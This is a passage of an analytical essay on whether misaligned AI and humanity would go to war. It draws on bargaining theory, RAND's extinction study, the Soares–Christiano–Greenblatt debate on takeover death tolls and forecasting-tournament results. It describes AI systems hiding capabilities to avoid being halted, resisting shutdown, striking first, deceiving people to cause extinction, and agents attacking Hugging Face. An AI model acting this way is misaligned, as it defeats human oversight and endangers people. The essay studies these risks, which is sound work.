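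Fearon illustrates the danger of a first-strike advantage with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace, and the threat of later retaliation doesn't help because the victim would be dead. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage alone has caused many wars, since the same European powers had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks it more often makes other problems worse by narrowing the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

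These conditions also exist in many disputes that never become wars. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that they are necessary but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Scholars can therefore use the theory to identify what would make war with AI more likely, but not to predict whether one will occur.

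### Why most wars end before everyone is dead

Fighting tends to resolve disagreements about which side is stronger. After several months of battles, both sides have a better idea of who would win, and each further month adds to their losses. At some point a settlement usually looks better than continuing, even to the side that is winning.

Surrender benefits both sides. The losers live, and the victor saves its soldiers and takes over farms, factories and people who can run them. Most conquerors have wanted subjects to tax or put to work, and killing a population that has stopped resisting would destroy much of what they fought for. After 1945 the United States occupied Japan and part of Germany and turned both into allies. But people will surrender only if they expect the victor to spare them, so an army that kills its prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight on.

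Fear of retaliation also limits wars already under way, because each side has cities and civilians that the other could attack. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, said that American forces in a nuclear war should aim at the enemy's military rather than its civilians, to give the enemy "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities".

States rarely negotiate such limits during a war. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that they instead look for focal points, options that stand out enough that each side expects the other to choose them. If several people must silently pick the same number above zero to win a prize, they tend to pick 1. In war, coastlines, rivers, borders and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as focal points. The United States and China, for example, fought each other in Korea without extending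 the war to each other's territory.

Expectations matter because a side that holds back alone can lose badly. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein shows this with a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. If q is the chance that the other side will hold back, then holding back has an expected payoff of 0.4q, and total war has an expected payoff of 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). Holding back is better only when q is above one half. A well-established custom can keep q high, but between two enemies with no shared customs, q might start below one half and stay there.

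### Wars of annihilation

Some victors have wanted to get rid of a population rather than rule it. Nazi Germany planned to starve tens of millions of people in eastern Europe so that Germans could settle the land, and it murdered about 6 million Jews, who could not save themselves by surrendering. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists killed at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days. The killers in these cases wanted land without its people or saw a group's existence as a threat, so surrender was worthless to them and they did not treat the victims' lives as something to bargain over.

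So the usual reasons for restraint are far from universal, even among humans. Other armies also had to step in, with the Allies ending the Holocaust and the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel force, ending the genocide in Rwanda. If AI systems were at war with all of humanity, no human army would be left outside the war to intervene.

### Why war with AI might be hard to avoid or limit

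Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the bargaining model to AI systems that can reason strategically, have roughly human-level power and have goals that conflict with ours. A single system, many copies of one model or a group of different systems could fight without having a government, and the conflict might look more like a civil war than a war between states. He assumes that both sides mostly act rationally, and argues that war would still be unusually likely.

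His first reason is that the two sides would probably disagree about who would win. States can count each other's tanks and study past wars, but nobody has fought an AI system, and its score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to how it would do in a conflict. Developers also poorly understand how their systems make plans. People who regard AI as a mere tool may also assume they would win and see no need to bargain with it.

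Capabilities would be even harder to judge if AI systems concealed them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows that if people would halt any system they found to be highly capable, every such system that valued continuing to operate would benefit from seeming less capable, whether or not it was aligned. In Mohseni's model, all highly capable systems hide their abilities if such systems are fairly rare and concealment is easy and hard to detect. Evaluations would then reveal little about capability when people most needed to know it, and catching a system hiding its ability would not show that it was misaligned.

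Goldstein's second reason is how quickly AI improves. Developers keep training models with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may increasingly improve their successors. Humans would then be in B's position in the example, facing an opponent that could not credibly promise to keep today's terms once it was stronger. An AI system that understood this might strike first. The same pressure could lead states to attack one another over AI.

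Some of the obvious compromises would themselves shift power. An AI system that people allowed to improve itself a little would be in a stronger position the next time they bargained, while one that accepted an off-switch would be in a weaker position. Goldstein compares this to the dispute between Israel and its neighbours over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage.

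His third reason is that the customary limits on war might have no equivalent for AI systems. Any general-purpose system might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians for people to spare in exchange for the safety of their own. AI systems might have no cities or territory, and biological weapons would not harm them, so a ban on such weapons would protect only people. Many data centres are in or near cities, so people might be unable to attack AI systems without killing other people.

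Goldstein may overstate this difference, because AI systems would depend on things that people could threaten, such as power stations, chip factories and data centres. These could serve as crude hostages. But people depend on power stations too, and an AI system with copies in many countries would lose much less from one destroyed building than a country would lose from a destroyed city.

He proposes measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth, which correspond to his first two reasons. He suggests creating focal points by separating military AI from civilian AI, or by giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that states publish "price lists" for attacks. In the AI version, each human city might be matched with a cluster of computers, which people would destroy if AI destroyed the city.

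Measurement and a cap look useful even if no one bargains with an AI system. Giving AI systems territory would be riskier. They would have something to lose, but they would also have a secure base, which could cause the kind of power shift that Goldstein warns about.

### When one side is almost certain to win

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human power, because much weaker ones would pose little danger and much stronger ones would not need strategy. He says that models of strategic conflict "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills". This is a large restriction, since many people who fear a takeover have superintelligence in mind.

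The bargaining range changes as power becomes more unequal. The most that humans could get from a settlement is their chance of winning the war plus the AI's losses from fighting it.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of the war to the AI | Most that humans could get |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The model doesn't predict war in the case shown in the last row. If both sides knew the odds, people would do best to accept whatever the AI offered, and the danger would come from those terms rather than from fighting. War would be more likely if people misjudged the odds, or if the AI found that even negotiating wasn't worth the effort. With so little to gain from a settlement, the AI would also have almost no reason to limit the fighting.

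If AI multiplied the world's output by a thousand, even 0.2% of it would be twice what the world produces today. But people also need land, and farming takes up about a third of the land on Earth. A 0.2% share of the land would not feed 8 billion people unless food production changed radically.

### Legal rights and trade

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a way to make peace worthwhile for both sides while their power is still comparable. They argue that present law would leave humans and misaligned AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. For example, an owner would prefer an AI system whose goals overlap 80% with the owner's to one whose goals overlap 40%. The owner of the 40% system therefore has a reason to shut it down and replace it, which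 gives the system a reason to resist, and its resistance gives the owner a stronger reason to shut it down.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a slightly more hopeful model, in which people can trust an AI system or try to disable it, and the system can cooperate or fight. Mutual trust and mutual attack can both be stable, depending on what each side expects. Peace stops being stable only when the AI's incentive to fight is strong enough, and expecting an attack strengthens that incentive. Reassurance would never be enough to prevent conflict in a prisoner's dilemma, but it might be in some cases if this model is the better description.

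Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AI systems with punishment would achieve little, because a system that already expects people to shut it down has little left to lose. They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would help, because such a right would benefit the AI only at people's expense, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful.

Instead they propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. They have in mind small, frequent contracts rather than a contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other, which nobody would be left to enforce after a breach. For example, people might give an AI system computing power for its own goals in return for a cure for a type of cancer. Each exchange would leave both sides better off, and an attacker would lose the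 benefits of all future exchanges.

Suppose an AI system holds 55 of the 100 in peacetime and a surprise attack would be worth 65. If trade with people brings it 2 a year, it does better to keep trading if it expects peace to last more than five years. If it were certain to win and would lose only 1 in the fighting, an attack would be worth 99, and trade would have to last more than 22 years to be the better choice. If people's work were also worth only 0.1 a year to it, trade would have to last more than 440 years. The argument is therefore strongest when AI systems are no more than moderately powerful and still need people.

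Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful for longer than many assume, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI system could do 100 units of research or 20 safety inspections in an hour, while a person could do one unit of research or one inspection. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to do one inspection, it could do five units of research. It therefore gains by paying a person anything less than the value of those five units to do the inspection instead.

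Comparative advantage explains why an AI might hire people, but not why it would leave them enough to live on. If the land and energy that support one person could run another AI system that did more valuable work, the AI would gain by taking them. Mohseni points out that even Noah Smith, an economics writer who thinks comparative advantage could preserve well-paid jobs, makes an exception for a case like this. The United States lost most of its horses and mules when tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike horses, people have property rights, but these would help little if nobody could enforce them against the AI.

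Salib and Goldstein call AI rights "not a panacea". As Mohseni notes, they also set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans.

### A peace that leaves people worse off

Mohseni's main objection is that avoiding war is too low a standard. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, and for humans that could be much less than they had before AI existed. Both sides could therefore accept a peaceful agreement that leaves people poorer than they are now.

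To find out when this would happen, Mohseni models an AI that doesn't care about people at all. It might still share resources with them for two reasons: it produces more with their help, or they could damage it if talks failed. People can remain better off than they were before AI only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ

Here x is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before, θ is the fraction of its full output the AI could produce without people, and γ is the fraction people could destroy. The table assumes people need 10% of resources.

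| Output without people (θ) | Output people could destroy (γ) | Upper limit on what the AI would concede | Could people be better off than before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 40% | Yes |
| 95% | 0 | 5% | No |
| 95% | 8% | 13% | Yes |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | No |

Even in the rows marked "Yes", people might do badly. An AI with a strong bargaining position would pay people only enough to keep them working, or as much as they could get by refusing to deal with it, whichever was more. Competition between AI systems for human workers could raise pay, but not above what the work was worth to the AI systems. People who controlled something essential, such as the supply of chips, might do well while everyone else lost out.

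An AI that needed nothing from people might also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this and agrees that people would then keep what they had. But the AI could still outbid them for resources, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, and so impoverish them without a war. That would depend on whether more resources eventually stop being useful for its goals.

Mohseni concludes that trade cannot replace alignment, which here means that an AI gives weight to human welfare for its own sake. An AI that needs nothing from people and can dictate the terms may have to give their welfare most of the weight in its decisions if they are to keep their pre-AI standard of living. If an extra unit of resources is worth nine times as much to the AI's own goal as to people at that standard, their welfare must get at least 90% of the weight. If it is worth 99 times as much, the minimum is 99%. These percentages depend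 on how one measures the two kinds of value, but the required weight approaches 100% if the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than people's.

Mohseni's argument is a strong reply to anyone who expects trade to protect people indefinitely. It is weaker as a prediction, because Mohseni assumes rather than shows that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. New kinds of work for people might keep appearing, and AI would need robots to mine, build and repair before it could do without people entirely. The argument is also not a reason against using trade to keep the peace in the meantime, and Mohseni agrees that the time gained would be useful.

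People could use that time to build what *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls commitment devices, which compel someone to keep a promise. These either penalise a breach or make it impossible, as when a general burns his boats so that his army cannot retreat. Mohseni wants people to create such devices while they can still halt the development of more capable AI, because later they would have to negotiate from a weaker position. But the devices would then have to keep working against a system that might be able to outthink whoever enforced them, and nobody has shown how to build a device that would.

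## Whether an AI that took control could and would kill everyone

People might survive even if bargaining fails and AI systems gain decisive power over humanity. To kill everyone, the systems would need a way to reach more than 8 billion people, including those on remote islands. They would also need a motive, or at least goals that gave them no reason to spare anyone. Much of the debate about motive has taken place in blog posts and comment threads, among people who already take the danger of a takeover seriously.

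### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation is an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to refute a sceptical hypothesis. As Michael Vermeer gives it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". The reasoning was that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all with any tools it might have.

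The team counted only the death of every human, so a catastrophe with survivors could not refute the hypothesis. They also asked only whether AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. They examined three methods.

| Method | What it would involve | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | AI brings about the use of the world's arsenals | No plausible way to cause extinction |
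| Pathogens | AI starts a pandemic, then kills the isolated communities that escape it | Possible, but the team could not say whether it was likely |
| Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) | Someone makes enough heat-trapping gas to leave the Earth uninhabitable | A real extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear |

RAND rules out nuclear weapons as a way for AI to kill everyone, for reasons similar to those in the studies of nuclear survivors. Vermeer writes that AI could not hit everyone directly or irradiate all the farmland even if it launched every warhead in the world, and that the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

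Diseases have a similar problem. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would also isolate themselves once they heard of the disease, so the AI would need another way to kill them. Even so, the team wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility" of extinction by this route, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

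Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team called this "a true extinction threat". However, the gases would be just as dangerous if humans released them without help from AI.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

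- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had all four, perhaps unintentionally. He concludes that it would be very hard for AI to cause extinction, though it is "not absurd" to say that it could.

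That is a fair summary of the findings, but the hypothesis was easier to defend than it sounds, because only a conclusive scenario could refute it. It could go unrefuted even if AI posed a substantial risk of extinction.

### Killing people after taking control

In a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, first objects that RAND studied only three methods, when a system much more intelligent than RAND's researchers might find others. One reader answered that even such a system would have a limited set of tools, and that critics ought to name a method RAND had missed. The Observatory is right that the three methods don't exhaust the possibilities, but pointing to methods nobody has thought of doesn't show how likely they are to exist.

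The Observatory's more important objection is that conquerors usually take control first and kill afterwards, if they kill at all. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. The occupiers later murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, which they could not have done before they controlled it. The Observatory argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

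RAND's conclusion is much weaker for an AI that has already taken over. Such an AI would, by definition, control the important physical systems. It would have little need to hide, because nobody could stop it. Isolated communities would also be less of an obstacle, because it could search for them for decades.

An AI that killed everyone would still have to run without people, which may be the hardest of RAND's conditions to meet. Power stations and chip factories need constant repair. According to The Sociable, RAND's team thinks that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down. The team also thought that an AI carrying out the pathogen scenario would need either human helpers or generally capable robots. The Observatory replies that the AI could hire or persuade people, and that such robots may not be far off. Another RAND paper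 warns that millions of robots might be only "a software update away" from serving as bodies for hostile AI. But robots that could do harm might not be able to run a whole economy. An AI that understood this would have a reason to keep people alive until it could replace them, so its dependence on people might delay extinction without preventing it.

The first condition, an objective of causing extinction, also looks less necessary after a takeover. RAND's team argued that nobody could carry out geoengineering on the required scale by accident, because it would mean hiding the work from human observers. An AI could overheat the planet as a by-product of its industry if nobody were left to object.

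### Origin, scaling and endgame

Cotton‐Barratt and colleagues use their three steps to extinction to explain why most disasters leave survivors. People can stop a danger at any step, and the scheme classifies dangers by how they get through each one.

The origin is how the danger starts. Some dangers are natural, such as asteroids. When a small group of people is responsible, the danger is "unseen" if they don't know about it, an "accident" if they know about it but don't intend the harm, and "malicious" if they intend it. When many people are involved, the corresponding terms are "latent", "commons" and "conflict". A commons risk is known, but people fail to stop it because they don't cooperate, as may be true of climate change.

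Scaling describes how the damage becomes global. An asteroid's effects are "large" from the start. An epidemic is "cascading", because it grows through many moderate steps. Nuclear war has "leverage", because a few people in a chain of command can set off enormous destruction in a few steps.

The endgame is how the danger reaches everyone. The danger might be everywhere people could live, like a poison throughout the atmosphere ("ubiquity"), or travel with people, like a disease ("vector"). Someone might deliberately try to reach everyone ("agency"). The danger could also make the Earth unable to support people ("habitat"), or permanently deprive them of something they need to survive in the long term, such as a working civilisation ("capability").

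| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and nobody survives the nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear, civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster kills the survivors | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| An AI rapidly improves itself and kills people so that they cannot interfere with its goals | Unseen | Leverage, or a fast cascade | Agency |
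| An AI in control makes the Earth uninhabitable through its industry | Unseen | Leverage, or a fast cascade | Habitat |

The first three rows follow Cotton‐Barratt and colleagues, and the fourth applies their scheme to another case. In 2020 they called the AI scenario "unseen" because nobody knew of a machine-learning method that could produce such behaviour. Researchers now test AI systems for signs of resistance to human control, so "accident" may be the better label.

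The most important difference between the two dangers is that an AI could respond to what survivors do. Soot from a nuclear war spreads with the wind and thins out over the years, regardless of how people manage to live through the cold. An AI that had a reason to kill everyone could find the survivors, work out what was keeping them alive and try something else. Cotton‐Barratt and colleagues note that a deliberate attacker can anticipate people's plans for survival. A remote island or stocked shelter is therefore less useful against such an AI than against a nuclear winter.

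Time also matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 separate groups survive a catastrophe and each has a 10% chance of dying out every year, independently of the others.

| Years of danger | Chance that a given group is still alive | Groups left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 279 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4 |
| 100 | 0.003% | Almost certainly none |

In this example, a nuclear winter would end after about ten years with hundreds of groups left, while an AI could keep trying to kill the survivors for a century. The survivors might hide better over time or found new groups, which the example leaves out, but they would have to keep succeeding for as long as the AI kept trying.

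The number of people who survived an AI takeover would depend much more on motive than the number who survived a nuclear winter, because an AI might decide to stop killing people, while soot would keep blocking sunlight whatever anyone intended.

### Reasons to kill

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives several independent reasons why he thinks an AI completely indifferent to people would kill everyone.

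An AI that took control might kill people to remove a threat, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent this. The AI might also want to use the matter in people's bodies and the energy stored in plants and animals. Or people might die as a side effect of something else it did. For example, the Earth would freeze if the AI built structures around the sun to capture its energy.

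Humans have not killed all the cows, which someone might take as a sign that an AI would spare humans. Soares answers that people keep cows because nobody yet knows how to turn the same matter into something more useful. Machines now do the work horses did, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people like having them around. Humans would be safe if an AI liked having them around, but Soares doesn't think anyone knows how to build such an AI.

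Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thinks Soares has picked some of the less likely reasons an AI would kill everyone. He doubts that an AI would gain much from the matter and energy on Earth. Soares's own figures support this doubt. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning the living things on a square metre yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, which would save the AI about ten days of collecting sunlight.

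Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems. Slowing down by a few days for the sake of people would barely harm AI systems as a group, but any one system that did so could lose a war against the others, so none could risk it. A weaker system might also kill a great many people during the takeover itself because it could not be sure of winning otherwise, whereas a much stronger one could easily make itself safe from people. Soares expects less fighting among AI systems because he thinks a single system could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

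Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, adds that an AI might have specific preferences about people because humans feature so heavily in its training data. It might prefer to change them in some way that amounted to killing them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely but not negligible.

### Reasons to spare people

The main argument against expecting an AI to kill everyone is that a very powerful AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people. If it planned to spread through space, its largest loss would come from the delay caused by developing more carefully on Earth. Greenblatt thinks this delay would probably be less than a month and would lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Christiano estimates the loss at between a billionth and a trillionth.

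To show how small that is, Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on animals they will never see and on many other things they care about only slightly. An AI that gave human survival even a tiny weight in its decisions might spare people, but a slight preference for people to be dead could be just as decisive.

The argument about rivals is also weaker if monitoring people would take few resources. In the discussion below Soares's post, one participant argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person and still use far less than a trillionth of its resources. Killing people might still take fewer resources than guarding them.

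An AI might give people's survival some weight for several reasons. It might have picked up some concern for them in training. It might keep them alive to trade with others who valued them, such as an alien civilisation it met later. Some writers also appeal to acausal trade, in which agents that never meet cooperate because each can predict how the other reasons. The AI might also be cautious because it suspected that it was in a simulation, run by someone who was testing how it treated a defeated humanity and would reward kindness. But such a suspicion can also make a system less careful, as it did with Mythos 5.

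Soares doubts that slight concern would save people. He thinks making an AI care about humans even a little would be almost as hard as aligning it fully. He grants that an AI might well care about something similar to humans, but says it could then replace them with altered copies that suited it better, which he would count as death. Christiano replies that Soares is far too confident about the psychology of advanced AI. He argues that preferences form messily, and that there are many ways an AI could end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it.

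Christiano's argument is stronger, at least on how confident we should be that an AI would kill everyone. It is hard to give an AI exactly the right goals. That is a good reason to expect wrong ones, but a weaker reason to expect goals that give people no weight at all. However, Soares is right that an AI that cared slightly about people might not care about what they themselves want. Greenblatt notes that an AI could keep humans alive in a shelter while its industry boiled the oceans.

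Slight concern might also have no effect. Greenblatt suggests that the AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, be in a race with other AI systems, or never get around to acting on so small a priority. Human organisations are usually bad at pursuing aims that matter very little to them. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also noted a concern but did not act on it.

### How many people would die

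Christiano thinks a takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but puts this at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill, on average, about half of the people alive at the time, and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. He reaches these figures by considering each cause in turn.

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Deaths short of or including extinction | Chance of extinction |
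|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| Preferences that lead an AI to kill people for their own sake | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including earlier failed attempts | 25% of people die on average, if industry does not cause extinction | 5% |
| All causes | About 50% of people die on average | About 25% |

Greenblatt calls these "low-effort notes" on a very speculative subject, and some of his definitions are unusual. He counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. His "deaths" include people whom an AI has, against their will, changed so much that they are effectively someone else. He also excludes takeovers in which AI systems gained power by trading with people and largely kept their agreements.

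His figure for industrial expansion depends mainly on two guesses. Let c be the chance that the AI cares about people at least slightly, and s the chance that this is enough to protect them from its industry. Then

chance that industry kills a large share of people ≈ 1 − c × s

Greenblatt puts c at about 85%. He first puts s at 80%, then raises it to 85% because some AI systems might care more than slightly. Together, these values give 28%, which he lowers to 25% because some systems might not want to expand quickly.

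A reader who liked his reasoning still put c at no more than 10% to 15%. The reader saw only a 1% chance that training would leave an AI with the right kind of concern, because training good enough to do that would probably have prevented the takeover. In the table, s stays at 85% and only c changes.

| Chance that the AI cares at least slightly (c) | Chance that industry kills a large share of people |
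|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 28% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 12.5% (middle of the reader's range) | 89% |

Two people who agree about everything else can therefore estimate very different death tolls because they assume different values for one number that nobody has measured. Experiments on present systems might provide some evidence about it, but what those systems care about could change as they become more capable.

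Greenblatt has changed his estimates over time. In the earlier discussion of Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill the rest, which made extinction about 33% likely. He later lowered the first figure to about 20%, which would make extinction at most 20% likely, and then settled on 25% in his notes. These changes are small given how uncertain the subject is, and they are a good reason not to read much into the difference between 20% and 30%.

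### Three different events

Takeover, mass death and extinction can have very different probabilities. An AI might take over and kill few people, or it might kill hundreds of millions in a failed attempt. Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates apply only if a takeover succeeds, so they exclude deaths from failed attempts.

An average death toll is also a poor guide to the chance of extinction. Suppose one kind of takeover has a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills nobody, while another is certain to kill half of humanity. Both kill half of humanity on average, but only the first could cause extinction.

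The overall risk of extinction is these estimates multiplied by the chance of a takeover. Carlsmith's original figures gave a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070. Combined with Greenblatt's 25%, that gives about a 1.4% chance of extinction. Carlsmith's figure would give more than 5% if a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares think. The calculation is rough because Carlsmith includes power that AI systems gain through peaceful trade and Greenblatt mostly does not. The chance of a takeover is also disputed. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open.

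Public discussion often uses the word "doom" for any of the three events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Amodei's higher number doesn't necessarily mean that he thinks extinction is more likely than Hinton does.

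Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt all think the exact death toll makes little difference to how much effort people should put into preventing a takeover. Christiano says the chance of billions of deaths would be unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%. But another participant in their discussion objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them that they will almost certainly die, if that is false, would mislead them about what matters most to them.

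The distinction also matters for comparisons with nuclear war. Luke Oman guessed that a severe nuclear winter would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction. Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would have a 1 in 4 chance, which is at least 2,500 times as high.

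## How forecasters and experts rate the two risks

Luke Oman and Ryan Greenblatt each guessed how a catastrophe would end once it had begun, and each considered only one of the two risks. A full comparison also needs estimates of how likely each catastrophe is to begin, preferably from people who have estimated both risks on the same scale. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022.

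### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about political and economic events a year or two ahead. The other 80 were experts, some on a particular danger such as AI or nuclear weapons and some on existential risk in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams with people from their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts as they went and could win prizes for good written arguments.

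The organisers could reward accuracy on questions about the next few years. But no one would be alive to be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, and other questions about 2050 or 2100 will take decades to resolve. For these questions they used reciprocal scoring, as Hadshar explains in a summary written with the institute. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored highest.

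### A ranking that reverses

The table gives the tournament's final median forecasts of catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people alive) by 2100.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters: nuclear weapons | Superforecasters: AI | Experts: nuclear weapons | Experts: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 4% | 2.13% | 8% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.074% | 0.38% | 0.55% | 3% |
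| Extinction divided by catastrophe | 1.9% | 18% | 6.9% | 25% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The bottom row is the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast, which gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill almost everyone. This is about 18% for AI (0.38 / 2.13) and about 1.9% for nuclear weapons (0.074 / 4). By this measure, an AI catastrophe is nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction, which more than offsets its being about half as likely to happen.

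These ratios are rough, because the person with the median forecast on one question may not have the median forecast on the other. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 10% chance and extinction a 0.01% chance, a second gives them 2% and 1%, and a third gives them 1% and 0.5%. The medians are 2% and 0.5%, which gives a ratio of 25%. Yet the first person thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of ending in extinction, and the other two think it has a 50% chance. A slow extinction might also never count as a catastrophe under the five-year rule. The reversal doesn't depend on the ratios, and nearly all of the superforecasters answered all four questions.

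The experts' forecasts put AI risk above nuclear risk at both thresholds. But 13 nuclear experts made the nuclear forecasts and about 30 AI experts made the AI ones, so the difference could partly reflect who studies each danger.

The superforecasters' ranking also depends on the date.

| Superforecasters' medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
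| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

They rated nuclear weapons 50 times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and 10 times as likely to cause extinction. AI becomes the greater extinction risk only in their forecasts for the period up to 2050. This makes sense if one thinks nuclear missiles are ready now but AI systems able to kill everyone are still decades away.

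The nuclear questions cover terrorist attacks as well as war between states, and the AI questions cover any extinction that AI causes, whether or not a misaligned system has escaped human control.

People often misquote the tournament's results. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped organise the tournament, recalled these as the figures for AI alone.

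### The reasons participants gave

Participants forecasting nuclear catastrophe disagreed about which past events to count. Most counted none, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. One team remarked that this choice could change the forecast by a factor of ten or more.

Many thought that a nuclear catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, would take either a large number of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, so some ruled out terrorists as a cause. Yet the superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe by then. These forecasts imply that about one in eight such attacks would lead to a catastrophe, which seems high if a catastrophe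 takes so many weapons.

When discussing extinction, participants pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and would be unlikely to target people in the Arctic or on remote Pacific islands. The experts' median estimate was twice the superforecasters' for a nuclear catastrophe, but more than seven times as high for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

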